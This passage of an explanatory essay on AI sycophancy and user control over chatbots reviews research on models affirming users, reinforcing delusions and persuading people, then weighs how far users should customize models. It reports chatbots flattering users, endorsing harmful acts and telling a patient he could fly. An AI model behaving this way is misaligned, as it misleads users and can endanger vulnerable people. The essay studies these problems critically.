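Having the user admit the mistake helped most. With Mem0, this cut the rate on moral questions from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memory could also improve answers when the user had been right and the model wrong. In those cases, the saved memories led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions. The systems carried good and bad corrections forward in much the same way.

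*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents that write notes about their users and rely on those notes in later chats. In tests on the model MiniMax-M3, fixing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. A user who has changed their mind should therefore look at what the product has saved.

The newest of these results don't show steady progress. GPT-5.1 resisted the students' memory profiles, but on moral questions GPT-5.2 gave way to Mem0's notes. The two tests used different questions and memory systems, so they can't show that the later model was worse. Both models are also behind the leading ones of late 2026, which seem to have no published tests of this kind. Results from a developer's interface may also not carry over to the ordinary app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that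 consumer apps add their own instructions and moderation, which can change a model's replies.

### What affirmation does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found that leading models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, which is the best-known figure on sycophancy. The researchers gave 11 models three kinds of prompt and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

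People endorsed the action in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models' rate was 48% higher. When the Reddit community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The 49% is probably the gap in percentage points between the models' rate and the human rate, rather than a sign that the models' rate was about one and a half times as high. The bar labels in the paper's chart show the difference from the human baseline, so for general advice the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87% compared with 39%. The three results average about 49 points, which matches the headline figure.

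Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that did one or the other.

Participants who chatted with the endorsing model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the difference.

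People still preferred the endorsement. They rated it higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some called a model that had merely echoed them "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than endorsement making them less so. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions soon after one exchange, and didn't check later whether anyone had repaired a relationship.

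The reply's effect on participants' judgment of the conflict depended on whether it endorsed their behavior, not on whether its tone was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. A user who wants a kinder assistant can therefore ask it to be gentle without asking it to take their side.

A chatbot may take users' side even with its default settings. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked the validating chatbot more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer messages to it. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

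### Chats that reinforced delusions

Chatbots have sometimes gone along with delusional beliefs. Jain and colleagues cite two cases from the *New York Times*. One man became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. ChatGPT told another man, a psychiatric patient, that he could fly from the top of a 19-story building if he believed enough. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University, reports that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, have documented delusions that emerged during heavy chatbot use. One of their patients, a young woman with no psychiatric history, was hospitalized.

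These cases show that a chatbot can take part in a delusion. They are weaker evidence that it caused one, since someone who is already becoming unwell may start talking to a chatbot for hours. They also can't show how common the problem is, because journalists and clinicians see the people who come to harm and not everyone else who uses the product.

UNU repeats the argument that even a fraction of a percent of users would be millions of people. The result depends entirely on the fraction, which is an assumption. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 1% would be 5 million people and 0.01% would be 50,000.

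Experiments can show whether a model can strengthen a false belief, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and it changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants trusted AI more after talking to the version that promoted the conspiracy.

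A later correction reversed the effect, and instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy. The participants were healthy adults who hadn't made up their minds, so we can't infer much from them about correcting someone with a fixed delusion. Instructions can help in that case too, at least in simulation. Jason Lee describes research at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies affirming delusions by 73.8%.

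### When the user's view came from the model

Models also influence users, so a correction may express a view that the model helped to form. Suppose someone discusses work with an assistant for several weeks and comes to share its opinion that loyalty to an employer is naive. They then tell the assistant to stop being so respectful toward managers. The assistant agrees, and its memory saves the opinion as the user's own, even though the assistant may have led them to it.

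How likely this is depends on how openly the model argues. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

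Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which put people into openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users have such conversations.

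This is good evidence that a slanted assistant won't quietly change everyone's politics. It is less reassuring about people who try to correct a model's values, because they often start an open argument themselves. Someone who debates fairness with a companion for an hour has chosen a conversation more like the one that moved opinion by 21 points. The companion usually has no instruction to persuade them, but it may still change their opinions. In the voice conversations that *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied, talking to a model shifted people's opinions even without such an instruction. The policy result also may not apply to personal matters, where one short chat made Cheng and colleagues' participants feel more in the right.

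People may also resist a model less than they would another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking to either a chatbot or a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against their initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. If that explanation is right, users who believe they can correct a model may be somewhat protected, because they are more likely to argue back.

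### The opposite-correction check

To find out whether a model has accepted a correction or is merely agreeing, a user can make the opposite correction and see whether the model accepts that too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) similarly tested whether a model endorsed both of two opposing positions. On the topics that elicited sycophancy, the model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt was written as if to a casual friend, compared with 5% when the wording was neutral and 2% when it addressed the model as an expert. Asking again in a new chat, in neutral words, can therefore help show whether the model was merely agreeing.

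Suppose a woman promises to drive her brother to the airport, but stays out until three in the morning and oversleeps. He misses his flight and pays $240 for another. She asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong, and it advises her to apologize and offer to pay the $240. She thinks this is harsh. To test the assistant, she makes two copies of the chat with memory off and sends a different objection in each.

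| | She objects that the advice is too harsh, because he should have booked a taxi as a backup | She objects that the advice is too lenient, because she should pay for his whole vacation |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that merely agrees | Says that missing the flight was really his responsibility | Says that paying for the vacation is the least she can do |
| An assistant that considers the objection | Says that a backup would have been wise, but he relied on her promise, so she should still offer the $240 | Says that her mistake cost him a flight and not a vacation, so the $240 is enough |

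The second column shows that the agreeable assistant would have accepted almost anything. If she had seen only the first, it might have seemed open to reason. Because replies vary by chance, she should try each objection several times. An assistant that gives way nine times out of ten in both directions is merely agreeing.

She can also retell the story as her brother would. If the assistant says her brother was careless when she tells her side, and says she was careless when she tells his, she can't rely much on either answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* uses the term moral sycophancy for affirming the user's side of a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

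The reasons an assistant gives also help distinguish a correction from mere agreement. "You make a good point" isn't a reason. A useful reason refers to something in the situation, such as the promise or the cost of the flight, and would lead to a different conclusion if that detail changed. Suppose she adds that her brother had texted her at midnight to say he'd take a taxi. The assistant should now change its advice, because he was no longer relying on her. Repeating its original advice would be stubborn. But a model can produce a plausible reason for either side, so she should check whether the reasons it gives against the two objections are consistent with each other.

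She can then ask for the same advice in a gentler tone. The assistant might open with "anyone can oversleep" and leave out the word "wrong". It should still say that she had promised, that he missed the flight because of her, and that he lost $240. If it says the flight was "missed due to a mix-up", it has changed the facts as well as the tone.

Enthusiasm is a poorer sign of sycophancy than uncritical agreement or obsequiousness. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement and 1.85 in obsequiousness, but by only 0.46 in excitement. A cheerful or calm tone may therefore not show whether an assistant is willing to disagree.

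The opposite-correction check doesn't work for matters of taste. An assistant should become blunter or gentler when a user asks it to, so accepting both requests isn't a sign of sycophancy. Accepting only one of two opposite corrections also doesn't prove that the accepted one was right. The models in Liscio and colleagues' experiment already leaned toward independence over security, so such a model might readily accept an objection that favors independence and resist an equally good one that favors security.

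A model that agrees less isn't always more accurate. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, an attempt to suppress sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity also reduced its agreement with well-established facts, from 100% to 70% under neutral wording. An instruction such as "always challenge me" could have a similar effect. A user can check for this by telling the assistant a few plainly true things and seeing whether it agrees.

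## Deciding how much control users should have

A user can test whether a correction worked and whether the model was just agreeing, but these tests can't show whether the user should have been able to make the correction. Someone might fully succeed in getting an assistant to call their medication poison, or a server's bot to hide every complaint about the server's moderators.

### The case for user control

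One set of defaults can't suit hundreds of millions of people with different values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed a few researchers' guidelines. They mention WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that favored Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. Any other single default would also be wrong for most of the world's couples. A user who can tell the model where they live and what they believe gets a better answer without making anyone else's worse.

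Users also notice harms that experts miss. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues describe how ordinary users detect a system's harmful behavior and investigate it themselves. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that when a photo showed a white person and a Black person, the automatically cropped preview often kept only the white face. They posted test images, swapped the positions of the faces and compared results in public. Twitter had tested the software for bias before releasing it and found none. Its later analysis found a modest preference for white faces and a larger one for women's, and the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped in its mobile app. The users knew less about the software than Twitter's engineers, but there were far more of them, and they tried photos the engineers hadn't thought of. ChatGPT users exposed GPT-4o's flattery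 in much the same way.

The last argument is that people generally have a claim to a say in decisions that affect them, even when an expert would decide better. Unlike the developer, someone who talks to a companion every day has to live with how it behaves.

These arguments support giving users different powers. Differences in values justify letting people adjust their own assistants. Users' ability to notice faults justifies giving them a way to report problems and requiring the company to respond, but the person who finds a fault isn't necessarily the right person to decide how to fix it. The argument that people affected by a model should have a say in it supports limits on users as well as powers for them, because a model's replies also affect people who never use it, just as some of the people whose faces Twitter cropped out may not have had an account.

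### How much say users want

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 users about system prompts, the instructions that most companies keep hidden. Of these users, 79% wanted some influence over the prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. More people preferred to set preferences without writing the prompt from scratch (20%), choose from presets (15%) or let the prompt adapt automatically (14%). One participant wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI."

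Participants had a stronger desire to see the instructions. Sixty-eight percent definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when the model gave medical or legal advice. Most wanted this even though 73% accepted that publishing system prompts could create security risks. The survey had already asked them to weigh the benefits and risks of these prompts, which may have made them keener to see the prompts.

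Seeing a chatbot's instructions would help users work out why it gave a particular reply. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in about a week, adding and removing lines about being politically incorrect. People could follow the changes because xAI had published them. If the instructions had been secret, users would have had to guess why Grok's opinions kept shifting.

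Social media has a longer history of personal controls. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people as they adjusted a simulated feed of 30 comments. Participants could block words, turn off "toxic" comments, or use sliders to set how toxic the comments could be or what proportion of them were toxic. These settings affected only the participant's own feed, and one man didn't regard hiding a post as censorship because everyone else could still read it.

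Many participants hesitated to filter much because they worried about missing something. One woman who had received rape threats wanted to see threatening posts, as a warning of danger offline. Others couldn't tell what "toxic" meant or how one level of a slider differed from the next. An Australian pointed out that a word many people would block is often friendly where he lives. Participants agreed that platforms should remove the worst posts for everyone. They also thought that no personal filter should block health information or news of missing children.

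These interviews are a good guide to how people think about control, but the comparison with chatbots is limited. A feed filter hides what somebody else wrote, while changing an assistant alters what it tells the user, who may have no other version to compare it with.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied how people would like to help shape a model's values. They held four workshops with 12 people who used language models for research. Participants first kept diaries of replies that didn't fit the situation. One had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another, who was planning a study with vulnerable people, objected to advice to include participants in the middle of a mental health crisis.

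The researchers derived four user roles from the workshops. A calibrator adjusts the model to suit the task. A sensemaker tries to understand the model's point of view before deciding how far to rely on it. A boundary setter decides when not to use it, and a community steward works on shared norms for its use. Participants' proposals included a map showing which countries an answer drew on, a "shut-the-fuck-up button", sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use.

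The study had 12 participants, recruited through the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how many users want each role. The researchers also handed out pictures of sliders and buttons, so it isn't surprising that participants proposed them. The more useful finding is that some participants didn't want to do this work at all, including one who had no interest in learning tricks for writing prompts. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that participation should be optional, which seems right, since someone who came for help with a bibliography, for example, hasn't agreed to help govern a language model.

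### Objections and replies

Users can steer a model in ways that harm other people, for example by having it write messages that wear down a former partner. This is a good reason to forbid particular uses, but not to stop the same user from choosing how the model speaks to them. Harms that build up across many users are harder to deal with. One person choosing an assistant that shares their politics doesn't harm anyone else, but Kirk and colleagues worry that millions of such choices could divide a society. Their evidence comes mostly from social media and search engines, so it justifies watching for this effect more than banning the choice.

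Some users are malicious. Kirk and colleagues imagine one who adapts a model to mass-produce misogynistic comments, and they cite GPT-4chan, a model whose creator trained it on an extremist forum. Defenders of user control can reply that such people will train an open model themselves, whatever ChatGPT's settings allow. This is only partly convincing, because a setting in a popular app is much easier to use than a training program. A better reply is that most settings are of little use to criminals. A fraudster gains almost nothing from choosing a gentler tone, so a company can give users wide control over tone while remaining strict about fraud.

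User control can also reinforce prejudice. The companion users in Fan and colleagues' study wanted less misogyny, but a misogynist could use the same methods to "correct" a companion that respects women. Fixed defaults contain prejudices too, and the people they insult can't change them. A sensible compromise is to let users choose how a model treats them while requiring its claims about other people to fit the evidence. Even then, a user can ask for only the true facts that suit their prejudice.

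Correcting a model is unpaid work, and some users of AI companions found it exhausting and distressing. One of Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees objected to designing filters for free on an app that was "supposed to be fun". Two others thought platforms should pay users for settings that double as training data. Kirk and colleagues add that the people whom the defaults suit least have the most to fix. All of this supports easier controls and better defaults. A switch would help someone who has to argue for an hour before a character stops insulting her, but a better default would help her more because she wouldn't have to correct the character at all.

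Offering users a switch can itself cause offense. In 2021, Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool for filtering abuse out of voice chat in games, with a slider for each category, such as misogyny. Critics thought it absurd to treat racism as something to turn up or down, and some asked why the person hearing the abuse should have to do the filtering. But one trans player welcomed it as much less work than muting people one at a time. Both sides had a point, because Bleep could spare her some abuse right away but would not justify leaving the abusers on the platform.

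The most serious objection is that companies could use customization to escape responsibility. If a chatbot harms someone who has changed its settings, the company can blame the settings. Neumann, Pi and Singh raise this risk, and Arzberger and colleagues want users to be able to push back or leave "without being made responsible for fixing systems they did not build". The company chose the weights, the defaults and the range of each setting, so it should be responsible for those regardless of what the user typed. A user who writes and publishes a cruel character should be responsible for that character. But companies write their own terms of service, so a court or regulator needs to enforce this division of responsibility.

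### Refusing a system instead of repairing it

Arguments about how to adjust a system assume that the system should be there, and some people reject that assumption. Some members of the gay gamers' Discord server wanted Claude confined to one channel, rather than made more polite. In the workshops, one group treated withdrawal as a deliberate choice, especially where using a model conflicted with care for vulnerable people. Two of the social media users Jhaver and colleagues interviewed had left Twitter.

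Refusal makes most sense when the harm comes from a system's purpose. Suppose an employer installs a friendly assistant that secretly reports workers' complaints to their managers. Making it kinder would do more harm because workers would confide in it more. Offering them a choice of personalities would distract from the question of whether the employer should run it at all.

Many people can't refuse to use an AI system. A student has to use a homework tutor if their school requires it, and a person who leaves a platform does nothing for those who stay. People who can't refuse need a way to object to the system as well as a way to correct it. A company or school that only lets them correct the system has already decided for them that it should be used.

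### Personalization within bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose a way to combine user control with limits. They define personalized alignment as adapting a model's output to an individual. The probability of each token then depends on the user as well as on the preceding text:

p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Here wₜ is the next token and Uᵢ is whatever the system knows about user i, for example from custom instructions and stored memories.

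Their proposal has three tiers, and a rule in a lower tier can't break one in a higher tier.

| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | Governments | No model may produce child abuse material or incite genocide |
| Organizational limits | Each company or group of developers | One company allows "anti-woke" jokes and another doesn't |
| Free zone | The user | Reading level, style and what the model remembers |

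Under the proposal, products can reasonably differ, because two companies can obey the same law, set different limits of their own and still give users plenty of control. The strictest rules apply where the harm is greatest.

The proposal depends mostly on the middle tier, though, and Kirk and colleagues accept that companies may set it according to their business strategy or desire for profit. A company whose companion app earns more from dependent users has a reason to let users choose settings that foster dependence. The proposal also has no tier for communities, although a moderator's settings affect thousands of people who aren't the user, and it barely covers legal requests that mainly endanger the person making them. Kirk and colleagues do acknowledge that a model can adapt to what someone wants without giving them anything they would endorse on reflection.

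### Individual settings and collective input

Suppose 70 people want a blunt assistant and 30 want a gentle one. A vote would give 30 people an assistant they don't want, while individual settings would let everyone have the one they prefer. Individual control is better here because one person's choice doesn't affect another's. But it can't settle which manner should be the default for new users, or what the model should refuse to do for anyone. Defaults matter a great deal because most people, as Neumann, Pi and Singh note, never change them.

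Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried to settle such questions by public vote in *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers turned proposals that both groups supported into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own replies. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's.

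Only about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution did as well as the other model on language and mathematics tests, and people found it about as helpful and harmless. It also showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age, disability and religion.

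The method worked partly by leaving out statements that failed to win support from both groups, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The vote therefore didn't settle how to weigh a user's freedom against harm to other people. The participants were all American, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. It later adopted a principle on disability rights from the project for Claude 3. OpenAI has also used public input while keeping the final decision for itself. According to its *Model Release Notes*, that input contributed to several changes to the Model Spec in September 2025.

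### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep fixed

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The order of authority is still OpenAI, then developers, then users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

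The new Model Spec gives users more control over style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already explained that the company leaves some behavior adjustable because no default works for all users and contexts. But OpenAI still sets the defaults. On the day it published the new Spec, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its Free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

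Users can't change the firm safety boundaries or the requirement for human oversight. The model is not supposed to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that more capable models have to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and must stay faithful to human intent and oversight when doing so.

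Some of OpenAI's rules protect users from their own requests. In October 2025 it added a root-level section, which users can't override, to discourage language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This applies even when a user regards the assistant as a companion. In the same update, OpenAI told models to acknowledge the feelings of someone with delusional beliefs without reinforcing the beliefs. A user who wants a devoted partner may find the first rule intrusive. It is also harder to justify than the second, because a person can want to rely on a companion without holding any false beliefs.

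Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, lets users adjust a similar range of behavior. They can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Operators can expand or restrict what users may change. Anthropic wants Claude to be warier of requests to loosen its defaults than of requests to be more careful, because being too careful by mistake usually does less harm.

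Anthropic also sets some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is in danger. It should never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. Claude also has a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Many users try to steer a model by arguing with it, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in these cases even if the argument is persuasive. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but it makes an exception here because the harm would be so severe.

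### How to judge a request

Published limits settle the extreme cases. For the rest, a company, a moderator or a user can work through four questions:

1. Would the request change the model's manner, its priorities or its facts? Manner is how it speaks, priorities are what it gives most weight to, and facts are what it presents as true.
2. If the request turned out to be a mistake, who would bear the harm?
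3. How far does the change reach: one chat, one account, a community or everyone?
4. Could somebody undo the change and its effects, and would they find out in time?

Users should be able to change the model's manner toward them with almost no restrictions. They should be able to change its priorities when any resulting harm would fall only on themselves or on people who have agreed to accept it. They shouldn't be able to make it present falsehoods as true, except in openly fictional settings. A user can reasonably ask an assistant to avoid a subject, but a user who makes it misreport the facts loses the information they need to notice that this was a mistake.

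As a change reaches further or becomes harder to undo, more of the people affected should have to agree to it, and they should be able to see it. These factors shouldn't be added up into a score, because a request that affects only one person and takes a second to cancel can still be bad if that person might die before cancelling it.

| | A companion should stop mocking the user's weight | An assistant should always endorse stopping medication | A bot should delete criticism of moderators |
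|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Manner | Facts | Priorities |
| Who bears the harm | Almost nobody | The user and people who depend on them | Members of the community |
| Reach | One user's chats | Every chat on the account | The whole community |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, by deleting the instruction | The instruction can, but an injury may not be | Posts can return, but members may have left |
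| Decision | Allow it | Refuse, but help with related requests | Refuse, and consider a narrower rule |

### The companion that mocks a user's weight

The companion's user is asking for ordinary courtesy in their own chats. If someone else wrote the cruelty into the character, the correction should apply only to this user, and the creator can keep the character as it is unless it breaks the app's rules. The app should make this correction easy, because users shouldn't have to work for hours to stop software from insulting them.

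The request changes only how the companion talks to the user, not the facts it gives. If the user later asks whether their weight affects their blood pressure, the companion should answer truthfully and without jokes.

The opposite request is less straightforward. Suppose another user wants the companion to mock their weight to help them diet. This request also concerns the companion's manner, affects one account and is easy to cancel. Many adults could reasonably ask for harsh encouragement. But the mockery could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder before they thought of canceling it, so the companion should stop if the conversation shows signs of the disorder.

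### The assistant that always endorses stopping medication

The user may have good reasons for wanting to stop a medicine, such as unpleasant side effects that their doctor dismissed. An assistant can take the side effects seriously, avoid lecturing, and help the user ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose safely. An adult is usually entitled to refuse treatment, and the assistant can respect that decision without calling it medically sound.

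The request is unacceptable because the word "always" fixes the answer before the assistant knows the medicine or the patient. Stopping some drugs suddenly, including certain treatments for epilepsy, can be dangerous. As a custom instruction, the request would still apply if the user asked about insulin next year, or if a relative borrowed the account to ask about heart medication. The user might also have written it while they were ill and least able to judge it.

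An instruction never to endorse stopping medication would fail for the same reason. Someone having a severe allergic reaction to a new antibiotic needs to be told to stop taking it and get urgent help.

### The bot that deletes criticism of moderators

Moderators who make this request sometimes have a real grievance, because members may insult them every day over work they do unpaid. But the rule would let moderators judge complaints about themselves. It would also hide evidence that other members need to decide whether the moderators are doing a good job, since members can't easily object to removals they never saw.

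Jhaver and colleagues distinguish personal from community moderation. A moderator who mutes critics changes only what they see, and should be free to do so when off duty, but a bot that deletes the criticism changes what everyone sees. The community could instead have the bot flag insults and threats against any member, including moderators, and let someone who isn't the target decide what to remove. The community should publish the rule and keep a record of removals that members can inspect.

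The developers' published limits offer less protection in this case than in the other two. The moderators are the bot's operator, so their instructions rank above those of ordinary members, and deleting criticism in a private community is usually legal. Botender's requirement of three votes wouldn't help either if three moderators cast them. The members should decide, and the moderators' critics should have enough time to make their case before the bot can delete criticism.
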